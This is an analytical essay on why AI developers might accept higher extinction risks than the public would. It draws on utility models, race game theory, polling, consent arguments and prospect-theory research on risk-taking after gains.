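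This works only if the developer's concern grows in proportion to the number of people. The developer in AI Impacts' other example, who values humanity's future at less than ten careers, is close to the one-in-a-billion case. Such a person might sincerely say they care a lot about humanity and still accept far more risk than the public would.

Altruism also has less effect when the gains are widely shared. Someone who cares equally about everyone alive, and expects AI to make them all 1,000 times richer, has the same 54% threshold as a selfish person.

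### Differences in risk aversion and age

If AI raised everyone's consumption 1,000-fold, average consumers with log utility would accept a 54% extinction risk, while those with a relative risk aversion (*γ*) of 2 would accept only 14%. A developer who is less risk-averse than most people could therefore launch a system they would refuse, even if the developer gained no more from it than anyone else.

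People who are more willing to take risks seem to be more supportive of AI development. In *Support for AI Development* (2024), people rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Each extra point was associated with a 0.2-point increase in agreement that they supported further development of AI. This is a correlation among the public, so it doesn't establish that developers are more willing to take risks than other people.

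A planner who maximizes average utility may accept an extinction risk that most people would reject. Suppose 30% of people have log utility, 70% have *γ* at 2, and everyone has a utility of 6 today. A thousandfold rise in consumption would increase average utility to about 8.8, so the social threshold would be 32%. At a 20% risk, the planner would go ahead even though 70% of people would have lower expected utility and would vote against it. The other 30% expect to gain so much that their gains outweigh the majority's losses.

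Age can divide people in the same way. The online essay *Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents* describes a choice between launching a superhuman AI today, with a 50% risk of extinction, and launching it in 70 years, with a 1% risk. A selfish 55-year-old might prefer to launch today, because they will almost certainly be dead in 70 years. A five-year-old with a 75% chance of living to 75 would do better to wait, which gives them a 74% chance of being alive after a successful launch.

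A developer's age widens the gap between the extinction risk the developer would accept and the risk the public would accept only if the developer has fewer years left than most people, because the public includes many old and sick people too.

### People who don't exist yet

Extinction would also prevent all future people from existing. Suppose there would be 100 times as many of them as there are people alive today, each with a utility of 6 if humanity survives, whether or not anyone launches AI now. An early launch would then expose them to the risk of extinction without benefiting them.

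For each living person, total utility without a launch is 6 + 600, or 606. After a successful launch that doubles living people's consumption, it is about 606.7. The social threshold is therefore 0.7 ÷ 606.7, or about 0.1%.

| Who counts | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| The developer alone | 54% |
| Everyone alive | 10% |
| Everyone alive and an equal number of future people | 5.5% |
| Everyone alive and 100 times as many future people | 0.1% |

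Some philosophers reject the last two rows because they think only people who exist, or will exist anyway, can be harmed. On that view, nobody is worse off for never having been born, so the social threshold goes back to 10%. The gap between the developer and the public would remain, but only because of the developer's larger gain.

People who accept duties to future generations might still not count so many of them. A commenter on the essay about selfish and altruistic risk tolerance argued that people are very bad at predicting more than about 20 years ahead, so in practice we can ignore all but one future generation. If that generation is as large as the present one, the threshold is 5.5%. The commenter also thought the real divide was between people who give the distant future great weight and those who don't, rather than between altruists and egoists. The population result supports this,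 since an altruist who counts only living people can have the same threshold as an egoist.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, calls arguments about the distant future an impractical detour, because AI might kill everyone alive by 2030. He calculates that a one-in-a-million risk of killing 8 billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". But if the product would also benefit those 8 billion people substantially, a planner who counted only the wellbeing of people alive today would easily accept that risk. The case for a threshold as low as one in a million must therefore rest on either the interests of future people or an objection that a sum of wellbeing leaves out, such as the lack of consent.

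Future people may also gain from AI, which can raise the social threshold instead of lowering it. Jones tested giving more weight to the future in the planner's decision, in the scenario where AI makes consumption infinite. With *γ* at 2, the threshold falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't affect the death rate. If AI halves the death rate, the threshold rises from 30% to 91%, because many future generations would also live longer.

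However, Jones compares using AI with never using it. If people could launch a safer system later, most future generations would get the longer lives anyway, and launching early would only put them in more danger. The 0.1% threshold depends on a safer launch being possible later, so it doesn't hold if this generation must choose between AI now and no AI ever.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also consider a planner acting for humankind. They find that, with realistic risk aversion, the planner may prefer not to build AI capable of doing all economically valuable work unless the extinction risk can be cut to zero. This result fails only if utility is unbounded, and even then the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk.

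### How long humanity should wait

Humanity, like a single person, may do better to wait for a safer AI launch. Suppose humanity faces a yearly chance *h* of extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war or engineered diseases, and that a successful AI would end those dangers. Suppose also that safety research reduces *p*, the risk that the AI itself causes extinction, by a fraction *s* each year.

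Waiting another year cuts the risk of a failed launch by about *sp*. It also exposes humanity to the other dangers for a year, which costs a chance *h* of losing a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − *p*. Waiting is worthwhile as long as *sp* is greater than *h*(1 − *p*). The two are equal, and it is time to launch, when

*p* = *h*/(*h* + *s*)

If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year and humanity's yearly hazard is 0.1%, the formula gives a maximum acceptable extinction risk at launch of about 1%. A selfish person who counts their own 2.5% yearly chance of death instead would accept a 20% risk. A government that saw a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction in a war would accept about 9%.

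The 1% figure assumes the only goal is humanity's survival. Waiting for the risk to fall from 20% to 1% would take about 30 years, and at a death rate of 2.5% a year, more than half the people now alive would die in that time. If a successful AI would have saved them, a planner who counts only living people would launch at a 20% risk, as the selfish person would. So this gap, too, comes from how much weight the planner gives future people.

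The 1% figure also depends on a background hazard that nobody knows precisely. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would let AI development continue if the chance of extinction were below 2%, a threshold he called his "Faust parameter". Aaronson argues that AI might save humanity from other threats. If safety improved by 10% a year, a 2% threshold would correspond to a yearly hazard of about 0.2%.

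Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. A social threshold has to cover the whole series, but a developer deciding on one release may consider only that release's risk.

### When sharing safety methods increases the danger

Because a selfish developer would accept a 20% risk of extinction, while the socially acceptable risk is 1%, safety research can lead to a premature launch. Suppose the risk from launching is now 25%. The developer would wait about two years, until it fell to 20%. If other researchers published a method that cut the risk to 19%, the developer would launch immediately, although humanity would do better to wait.

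Whether publishing the method increases the risk of extinction depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the developer would have launched two years later at a 20% risk, publication slightly reduces the danger. But suppose a government would have taken control during those two years and waited until the risk fell to 1%, which would have taken about 32 years in all. The total chance of extinction, including the background hazard, would then have been about 4%, and publication would have raised it to 19%.

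A developer may also respond to better safety methods by building something more powerful. Economists call this *risk compensation*, and the usual example is a driver who goes faster in a safer car. *Notes on risk compensation* models a lab that first sees how much safety work others have done and then decides how capable a system to deploy. If the lab prefers life without AI to extinction and always gains utility from more capability, extra safety work can lower everyone's chance of survival.

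For example, suppose life without AI is worth 10 units of value more than extinction, and each unit of capability adds 1 more unit of value if all goes well. Let the chance of survival be e^(−*C*/*S*), where *C* is capability and *S* is the amount of safety work. If *S* is 10, the lab does best by deploying nothing, so there is no extinction risk. If *S* is 12, it deploys 2 units of capability and accepts a 15% risk. If *S* is 20, it deploys 10 units and accepts a 39% risk.

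The result changes if capability can't keep adding utility. If no system could add more than 2 units, the risk would still rise from zero to 15% at first, but it would then fall to about 10% when *S* reached 20 and to 2% when *S* reached 100. Aircraft probably followed this pattern. Nobody would fly regularly if planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, so early improvements led to more crashes by making people willing to fly. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because passengers gain little from reckless flying.

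The case against sharing safety methods is strongest when the extinction risk is just above the level a developer would privately accept and the developer still has much to gain from more capability. The case is weak if the developer would launch anyway, because then a safer system is better for everyone.

### Consent

Häggström's objection about consent applies even if a gamble raises everyone's expected utility. He compares the developer to a taxi driver who wants to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge with a family in the back seat, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the developer, the driver asks the passengers first.

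Medicine usually requires informed consent, which lets each patient refuse a treatment after learning its risks. Häggström doubts that this rule can work for a technology that affects the whole world, because one refusal could stop almost any large project if everyone had a veto, and without vetoes some people would bear risks they had rejected. He therefore argues for collective consent, through elections in which voters understand AI risk and it is a central issue.

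Voters may not yet know enough about AI for that. In a survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, most said they had at least a basic understanding of AI, but few claimed advanced knowledge. About 44% had used it very little or not at all.

Someone who favors going ahead could reply that delay also imposes a risk without consent, since a patient who would die without an AI-designed treatment never agreed to wait for it. This is a good reason not to treat stopping as the default, but it doesn't give a company the right to choose for everyone. Voters could weigh the patient's interest against other people's fears, whereas a developer acting alone can ignore both.

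Under majority consent, a majority could still impose the gamble on an unwilling minority, and young children and future generations can't vote. But it would prevent a planner who adds up utilities from accepting a 20% risk that 70% of people reject.

### What the public would accept

Recent American polls suggest that the public wants AI companies to be more careful, but they don't show how much risk people would accept. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents are concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and 86% support independent safety standards for AI companies. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an Associated Press poll in which 64% of respondents thought development was too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten considered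 it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

Most of these people may not want to give up the technology. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. That fits the timing rule better than a choice between launching now and never launching, because someone can refuse today's risk and still want the benefits later.

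The polling company Public First asked about trade-offs more directly in a survey for *Politico* in September 2026. According to Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report from Russia's state news agency, 43% of respondents would accept the United States falling behind other countries if that made AI safer, while 37% would take the risk to stay ahead. Forty-eight percent supported a pause in developing more advanced systems, and 31% wanted development to continue.

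In the same survey, 78% saw at least some risk that AI would destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. Only 22% denied the risk or gave no answer. At least 9% of respondents must therefore see some risk of extinction and still want development to continue, so the extinction risk they accept is evidently above zero.

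But a person who calls the risk "moderate" might mean 1% or 30%, and someone who supports a pause might still accept a 5% risk after it ends. Public First also ran its survey during a public argument about extinction, after two Anthropic employees put the chance at 10% within a decade, and that may have affected the answers. The polls are therefore good evidence that many Americans want a slower and safer approach than the one they see, but poor evidence of whether they would accept a final risk of 10%, 1% or 0.1%.

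## How rivals change the personal cost of a shared risk

The risk thresholds so far compare launching an AI system with nobody launching one. A developer with rivals may not have the second option. If someone else would build the system anyway, a developer who refuses gives up the prize and may still die in the catastrophe.

### Added risk

Suppose a rival will launch with 90% probability if a developer holds back, and any launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone. Holding back leaves the developer with an 18% chance of death (0.9 × 20%), and launching raises it to 20%. Launching therefore adds only 2 percentage points to the developer's own risk, and it gives them a chance at the whole prize.

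In the toy example, success raises the developer's utility from 1 to 1.1, so without rivals they would refuse any risk above 9.1%. Suppose they would get only the bystander's 1.01 if a rival succeeded. If the rival has a 90% chance of launching and the risk is 20%, holding back is worth about 0.83 to the developer (0.9 × 0.8 × 1.01 + 0.1 × 1), and launching is worth 0.88 (0.8 × 1.1). They therefore launch at more than twice the risk they would accept without a rival. They would still launch at that risk as long as the rival's chance of launching was above 62.5%.

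If the rival were certain to launch, the developer would launch too at any risk below 100%, because their chance of dying would be the same either way and 1.1 is better than 1.01. Even a founder who already consumes $40 million a year and cares only about money would launch, though the same founder might refuse a 1-in-1,000 risk if nobody else were building AI.

### Why the catastrophe drops out of Tan's model

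Tan works this out for a race between two players, such as the United States and China. Whoever deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. Let *V* be the value of the AI if it works safely, *π* the probability that it does, *S* the follower's share of the value and *I* the leader's cost of launching. If the AI isn't safe, each player loses *D*. Their average payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
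- Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves (1 − 2*S*)*πV* − *I*, which doesn't contain *D*. So a player choosing between leading and following will make the same choice however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose the winner takes everything, the AI is worth $200 billion, launching it costs $80 billion, and it has an 80% chance of being safe.

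| Each player's loss in a catastrophe | Payoff from launching first | Payoff from letting the rival launch | Advantage of launching first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | −$120 billion | −$200 billion | $80 billion |
| $4 trillion | −$720 billion | −$800 billion | $80 billion |

Both players would be better off if nobody launched, but each would rather launch than let the other do it. Tan calls the range of AI values where this happens the "suicide region". In this example, each player does better by beating the rival whenever the AI is worth more than $100 billion. But if a catastrophe would cost each player $1 trillion, launching is better than a world without the AI only if the AI is worth more than $350 billion. If a catastrophe would cost $4 trillion, that figure rises to $1.1 trillion. The $100 billion threshold stays the same, so a worse catastrophe widens the range of loss-making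 launches without making either player more willing to launch.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a side that doesn't strike can expect to survive. Waiting is then worth zero instead of minus $200 billion, so the loss from a war counts fully against striking first.

Tan expects that a smaller AI disaster would do little by itself to slow developers down, although some people hope it would frighten them into doing so. Tan's examples are a trading program that crashes the world's markets and a power-management system that cuts off hospitals. Such disasters would mainly raise the players' estimates of *D*, which cancels out. They would help if they led governments to change the payoffs, for instance by making the leader pay a penalty or share the prize.

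This may be too pessimistic, because a disaster could also lower the players' estimates of *π*. That effect does not cancel out, since an unsafe system wins no prize. In the example, if both players came to think the AI had less than a 40% chance of being safe, the expected prize would no longer cover the $80 billion cost of launching, and neither would launch.

### Whether the rival would really launch

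Tan compares launching with a rival's launch and leaves out the possibility that neither happens. If the rival would launch only with probability *q*, holding back has a 1 − *q* chance of preventing the catastrophe altogether. In the winner-takes-all case, the advantage of launching becomes

*πV* − *I* − (1 − *q*)(1 − *π*)*D*

The size of the catastrophe now matters again. In the $200 billion example, launching is better only if *q* is above 60% when a catastrophe would cost each player $1 trillion, above 90% at $4 trillion, and above 99% at $40 trillion. A government that counts all its citizens' lives would therefore need to be almost certain about its rival. A selfish developer counts only one life, so *D* stops growing for them once the catastrophe is bad enough to kill them. Bounded personal downside does make the developer more reckless here, because a much weaker suspicion about the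 rival is enough to justify launching.

It isn't clear that China, the main foreign rival, would launch. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking such a race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, answered calls for a ban by pointing to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The plan is good evidence that a large Chinese company wants to build superintelligence, but weaker evidence that the company would launch a system it thought had a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

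A company also has rivals at home. If four of them each had an independent 50% chance of launching, the chance that at least one would launch would be about 94%. Their decisions are unlikely to be independent, though, because companies watch one another. If one company's restraint made the others more cautious, its choice would matter more than it would if they decided independently.

### Whether the rival is equally dangerous

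The catastrophe cancels out exactly only if both players' systems are equally dangerous. Suppose a developer thinks their own launch would carry a 20% risk of death and their rival's a 30% risk. If the rival has a 90% chance of launching, holding back leaves a 27% chance of death. Launching first reduces it to 20%, so the developer's added risk is minus 7 percentage points. The developer can therefore believe that launching protects everyone, including themselves.

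Tan calls this extra reason to launch the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people who fear AI most may be the most eager to launch first. In the $1 trillion example, beating a rival whose system carried a 30% risk would save a player $100 billion in expected losses. That is more than the $80 billion cost of launching, so the player would launch even if the AI were worth nothing to them.

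If the rival's system carried only a 10% risk, letting the rival win would cost the player $100 billion on average and launching first would cost $120 billion, so the player would wait. The decision therefore depends heavily on whether the player believes the rival is more careless. Developers can easily believe this without good evidence, and if two developers each think the other's system is more dangerous, at least one of them is wrong.

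### Whether restraint changes anything else

The 2-point figure also assumes that only the first launch matters. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same assumption, on the grounds that the first superintelligence could defeat or prevent any later one. If it couldn't, a second launch would add a second risk. Suppose the rival has a 90% chance of launching whatever the developer does, and each launch carries an independent 20% risk. Holding back leaves the developer with an 18% chance of death, and launching raises it to about 34%. The added risk is about 16 points instead of 2, so the developer in the toy example would hold back.

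Restraint can also change what the rival does. If holding back lowered the rival's chance of launching from 90% to 50%, the risk the developer adds by launching would rise to 10 percentage points. Holding back may also reduce the danger by delaying the rival. If the rival needed two more years and safety research reduced the danger by a tenth each year, the developer's chance of death after holding back would be 14.6% instead of 18%.

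Governments can also threaten a rival who races. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when both sides can deter each other this way, both slow down. It also warns that the threats could escalate, in the worst case to missile strikes on data centres and a risk of nuclear war. A company can't make such threats, so deterrence gives governments more reason than founders to doubt that the race is unstoppable.

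### When mutual restraint can hold

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. People often describe the AI race this way. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is large enough.

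In the model, two countries each choose between developing AI at a normal pace and accelerating at the expense of safety. One of them will get the technology first and receive *A*, while the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If only one country accelerates, the other's chance of coming first is *x*, which is less than one-half. If either country accelerates, the danger reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*.

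A country that accelerates while the other keeps to the normal pace gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) from its better chance of winning but loses *c*. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than *c*, and a *coordination game*, in which each country wants to do whatever the other does, if the gain is smaller. With invented values of 100 for *A*, 20 for *B* and one-quarter for *x*, the gain is 20.

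| One country's average payoff | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the normal pace | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| The other accelerates alone | 30 | 10 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

With a shared cost of 10, a country gains by accelerating whatever the other does. With a shared cost of 30, mutual restraint gives each country 60 and is stable, because neither would gain by breaking it. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country that slowed down alone would reduce its payoff from 30 to 10.

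This table also shows Tan's result. If the other country is already accelerating, joining in gains 20 whether the shared cost is 10 or 30. In both models, accelerating is the better response to a rival that is certain to accelerate. The models differ because in Abraham and colleagues' model, each country's choice can determine whether anyone takes the dangerous route.

How much a country has to trust its rival depends on the shared cost, *c*. If the rival keeps to the normal pace with probability *r*, restraint is better when *rc* is more than 20. The country therefore needs to be at least two-thirds sure of its rival if the shared cost is 30, but only 20% sure if it is 100. Because trust matters, Abraham and colleagues emphasise ways to verify what the other side is doing. If the countries choose repeatedly, each can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. That threat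 works best when the decisive technology is unlikely to arrive soon and slower development brings large benefits in the meantime, so it may fail when the technology is close and the countries most need restraint.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls the same kind of game a "trust dilemma" and argues that the dangers of superintelligence are extreme enough to produce one. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates that mutual restraint becomes stable once the risk of catastrophe reaches 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, or 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

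For a selfish person, this figure equals the private threshold, because it is the risk at which launching alone stops being better than nobody launching. Restraint can therefore hold among developers who would refuse the gamble if they had no rivals. Agreements would be much harder to keep with a founder who hopes for a far longer life than with a very rich one who wants only money. One commenter raised this problem, and the post's author replied that company chiefs may well be thinking about life extension, even if government leaders mostly aren't.

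Roussel and colleagues find conditions in which a country should pause even while its rival races. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that a country that pauses to work on safety might still finish first. They give formulas that can be applied to two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to succeed. Once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, each country should pause if the other does. Once it is about 8.9 times as bad, each should pause whatever the other does.

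The reason is that a country that pauses still has an 18% chance of winning with a safe system. The developer in the toy example, who thinks death is ten times as bad as winning is good, would also pause under these assumptions. If pausing meant certain defeat, the catastrophe would again cancel out of the developer's comparison, and the developer would race. Whether a careful developer could realistically come first is therefore one of the most important disputed facts, and neither model can settle it.

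### Danger and impatience

A high risk of extinction might also make people less patient. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner conclude that this can weaken the incentive to invest in preventing extinction, because a benefit ten years away is worth less to someone who may not live to enjoy it. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of dying each year from ordinary causes. Their chance of being alive in ten years is 90% if there is no risk of extinction, but only 54% if there is also a 5% yearly risk of extinction. A project that costs 60 now and returns 100 in ten years is worth doing in the first case but not in the second.

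They allow one exception, when people believe that a particular measure will reduce the danger. The exception is large because reducing the danger is the purpose of safety work. One can use the same model to compare how much expected life a person would gain from different measures.

| Yearly extinction risk before | Yearly extinction risk after | Expected life gained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 7.5 years |
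| 5% | 4.9% | 3 months |
| 5% | 2.5% | 12 years |

Halving the danger is worth more to a person when the danger is high, but removing a fixed tenth of a percentage point is worth far less, because something else will probably kill them anyway. A developer who believes that rivals create most of the danger would therefore expect to gain very little extra life by making their own system safer or not building it. A developer who creates most of the danger has a strong selfish reason to reduce it, which fits Growiec and Prettner's finding that a planner who controls the whole risk would spend heavily on safety.

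### What developers believe about their own influence

Premise 4 is that a developer's choice affects whether or when the gamble goes ahead. The fear of dying in a shared catastrophe can restrain a selfish developer only to the extent that they believe this. A developer who thinks the gamble depends entirely on their decision will see launching as adding 20 percentage points to their risk of death, while one who thinks a rival will almost certainly launch anyway will see it as adding only 2. Developers who want the prize therefore have a motive to be overconfident that a rival will launch.

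Even if each developer is right that the others would build anyway, together they still control the outcome. Each might add only 2 percentage points to the danger by going ahead, but the whole 20% risk would disappear if they all stopped. A developer can therefore keep building and still sincerely support the joint slowdown that several AI leaders have called for, because stopping together would make it much safer than stopping alone.

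## Past gains and the risk-taking of people who are already successful

In expected utility theory, how people got their wealth doesn't affect their choices. Suppose two founders each have $10 billion, but one was poor last year and the other has just lost $90 billion. If they have the same tastes and beliefs, the theory implies that they should make the same choice about launching a dangerous AI system. Real people might choose quite differently.

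### Prospect theory

In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) asked students and university staff to imagine choosing between sums of money. In one question, 80% of 95 people preferred a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds, about a month's income for a typical family, to an 80% chance of 4,000. When the same sums were losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble would cost them 3,200 on average.

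Concave utility can explain the first choice but not the second, because a risk-averse person would rather lose 3,000 for certain than take a gamble that loses more on average. Prospect theory explains the switch by assuming that people judge each result as a gain or a loss from a *reference point*, the level of wealth or success they compare it with. The second thousand gained or lost feels smaller than the first, so people are cautious about gains but will gamble to avoid a sure loss. People also feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, which is called *loss aversion*.

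*Deal or No Deal?* (Post, van den Assem and colleagues, 2008) illustrates the theory with a standard formula. If *R* is the reference point, a result *x* above it has a value of (*x* − *R*)^0.88, and a result below it has a value of −2.25 × (*R* − *x*)^0.88. The exponent makes the curve flatten as results move away from *R* in either direction, and the 2.25 makes a loss weigh more than twice as much as a gain of the same size.

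In its plain form, the theory predicts that a winner will be cautious. Suppose someone has just won $100 and is offered a 50-50 bet that would cost them $50 if they lost. If they already regard the $100 as theirs, the formula implies that they will accept only if they could win at least $126. If they still count from where they stood before the win, every possible result is a gain, and they will accept if they could win about $53. In both cases they turn down a fair bet, which would pay $50, but in the second they come close to accepting it.

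### Playing with the house's money

Thaler and Johnson (1990), in *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, ran experiments with real money and found that people took more risk after a gain. They called this the *house money effect*, because winners seemed to feel they were playing with the casino's money. People who had lost usually became more cautious, unless the next gamble offered a chance to win the loss back. According to the summary in *The effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking*, Thaler and Johnson explained the effect by proposing that winners treat later losses as reductions in their gains until those gains are gone.

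The formula shows why the size of the next loss matters. For the person who has just won $100, the smallest prize that would make an even bet acceptable is:

| Possible loss | If they regard the $100 as theirs | If they count from before the win |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $126 | $53 |
| $100 | $251 | $120 |
| $200 | $503 | $418 |

In the last row, the winnings cover only half of the possible loss, and most of the caution returns. Post and colleagues also note that the house money effect is weak when a new loss could exceed the earlier gain.

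Gamblers show some of the same behaviour outside the laboratory. *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?* followed individual horse-race bettors, who placed riskier bets after gains, mostly spending money they had already won, and bet more cautiously after losses. They liked to break even, but this didn't necessarily lead them to take bigger risks.

Other research suggests that the effect is less general than its fame implies. *Windfall Gains and House Money* separates money that people win by taking a risk from money they receive without taking one, such as a fee for turning up to an experiment. Windfalls consistently made people more willing to take risks, but winnings had this effect much less reliably. A founder's fortune usually comes from a risky business, so it is closer to winnings than to a windfall.

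### Deal or No Deal

Post and colleagues studied similar choices, with far more money at stake, in the television game *Deal or No Deal*. In the Dutch version, the contestant picks one of 26 closed briefcases, which contain sums from €0.01 to €5 million. They then open other briefcases in stages, ruling out the sums they find as the contents of their own. After each stage, a "banker" offers to buy their briefcase for a sure sum, and the contestant accepts or plays on. Opening a briefcase with a small sum is good luck, because the larger sums are still in play.

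Post and colleagues analysed the choices of 151 contestants in the Netherlands, Germany and the United States. The average prize was about €400,000 in the Dutch version, €25,000 in the German one and €100,000 in the American one. They counted a contestant as lucky if their average remaining prize would still be among the best third for that round after they opened the largest sum left. Unlucky contestants would still be among the worst third after opening the smallest. The contestants accepted the following shares of the banker's offers:

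| | Unlucky contestants | Neither | Lucky contestants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 14% | 31% | 25% |
| Germany | 3% | 17% | 13% |
| United States | 8% | 18% | 14% |

Bad luck affected contestants' risk-taking much more than good luck did. When a Dutch contestant called Frank opened the briefcase holding €500,000, his average remaining prize fell from about €102,000 to €2,500. He later refused a sure €6,000 for an even chance of €10 or €10,000, and won €10.

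Lucky contestants accepted only four to six percentage points fewer offers than those with neither good nor bad luck. These raw figures don't adjust for the exact offers each person faced, but Post and colleagues also fitted models that did. A version of prospect theory in which the reference point moves slowly after good or bad luck correctly predicted 85% of the Dutch decisions, compared with 76% for expected utility theory.

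They then had 80 students play the game in a classroom, half for an average prize of about €40 and half for about €400. The tenfold difference had almost no effect on when the students stopped. Luck within the game had a large effect, though again mostly when it was bad. In the €40 game, students accepted 3% of offers when unlucky, 19% when lucky and 21% otherwise. Their choices apparently depended on how the money compared with what they had expected, so that €100 would please a student in the first game but disappoint one in the second.

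Studies of the show in other countries got mixed results. Rae and Pyke found some evidence that both winners and losers became less cautious. Australian producers sometimes offer another gamble to a contestant who has already taken a deal. *Does risk aversion vary with decision frame* reports that contestants' risk aversion differed in these extra rounds, as we would expect if their reference point had moved. But *Decision making under risk in Deal or No Deal* (de Roos and Sarafidis, 2010), a study of 399 Australian contestants, could not confirm that people value a gamble more once they own it. Post and colleagues describe a British study that found no loss aversion.

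### Gains on paper

A founder whose fortune is in company shares has a *paper gain* until they sell the shares and *realise* it. *The Realization Effect* (Imas, 2016) used this distinction to explain why some studies found more risk-taking after a loss and others found less. People took less risk after a realised loss but more after a paper loss.

Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber replicated the experiment and extended it to gains. According to a poster on the project by Mueller Dethard (2018), people became more cautious after a realised gain and less cautious after a paper gain. One explanation is that cashing in closes a mental account, so people then regard the money as their own and count any later loss in full.

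On this account, founders might become more cautious after selling some of their shares. That would work against the effect of having other wealth to fall back on, which makes a risky option easier to hold.

However, Mueller Dethard found no such difference unless the gamble was *positively skewed*, that is, it offered a small chance of a large gain. A young company is usually a bet of this kind. Launching an AI system with a 95% chance of success and a 5% chance of killing everyone is *negatively skewed*, since it has a small chance of an enormous loss. *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes* (Nielsen, 2019) reports a large experiment in which people tended to choose negatively skewed gambles. They took more risk after gains and less after losses, and it made little difference whether the earlier result was realized or only on paper. So past success might still make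 a founder bolder about a dangerous launch, but selling shares probably wouldn't undo the effect.

The limited evidence on chief executives points the other way. The *Academy of Management Journal* study described in *Chief Executive* magazine linked large paper gains on options to less risk-taking. The executives apparently regarded the gains as their own and wanted to protect them. This study examined actual business decisions, whereas Nielsen's examined laboratory gambles. However, option gains can vanish if the share price falls, which is a good reason for caution under any theory.

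### Billions in hand and still behind

Kahneman and Tversky recognised that people sometimes measure gains and losses against what they expect or hope to achieve, and that someone who hasn't accepted a loss may take gambles they would otherwise refuse. A founder who compares themselves with the people who shaped history may therefore feel behind despite having billions.

Suppose a founder with $10 billion can stake all of it on a bet that would turn it into $100 billion. The bet would be fair if it had a 10% chance of success. If the founder weights each outcome by its probability, the formula's result depends heavily on the starting point from which they count gains and losses.

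| What the founder counts from | Lowest acceptable chance of success |
|---|---|
| The $10 billion they have now | 25% |
| Zero, where they started | 13% |
| The $100 billion they aspire to | 9% |

The founder who treats the fortune as house money is less cautious but still wants better than fair odds. Only the founder who feels $90 billion short accepts a bet that loses money on average.

A German contestant called Susanne may have felt something similar. She had reached the last round with an even chance of €100,000 or €150,000, both far above the show's average prize, and she refused the banker's offer of €125,000. If she had counted from €100,000, the formula says she should have accepted anything above about €122,700. If she had already set her heart on €150,000, she should have held out for about €127,300. Post and colleagues attribute her choice to house money, but a high aspiration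 fits it at least as well. (She won the €150,000.)

Having money to spare is a different reason to take risks. Someone with $10 billion can lose $1 million without changing how they live, whether they earned the fortune, inherited it or once had ten times as much. The evidence from *Deal or No Deal* that wealth itself matters is weak. According to Post and colleagues, an Australian study by Mulino and colleagues found that risk aversion varied with age and gender but not with wealth. But none of the contestants was a billionaire, so we can learn little from this about the very rich.

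Status could matter by changing the reference point people use to judge their success. A founder may look hugely successful beside old school friends but mediocre beside the head of a larger company. If they care mainly about the second comparison, each success may introduce them to richer peers and raise the standard again. That would explain why some people remain unsatisfied after making a fortune, but these experiments tested neither status nor lifelong ambition. Moonshot pay awards are a closer match to this kind of ambition because they set executives an extreme target, but the studies of those awards did not measure how much risk the executives took.

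### Why death is different

Contestants on *Deal or No Deal* cannot lose their own money, and even Frank left with €10. A founder who dies in an AI catastrophe loses their fortune and also their life, which they had before they made the fortune, so they cannot treat the whole loss as a loss of earlier winnings.

Suppose a founder once lived like an average American and now consumes $40 million a year. Under the utility curves from the discussion of personal risk, becoming rich accounts for only about a seventh of the utility they would lose by dying if *γ* is 2, and a little over half if utility is logarithmic. The house money effect should therefore be weak for a bet that might kill the founder, as it was in the $200 row of the earlier table.

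The effect could apply much more directly to a disaster that bankrupts the company and kills only other people. The founder might then see the worst case as going back to where they started, and take a risk they would have refused if the money had felt like their own.

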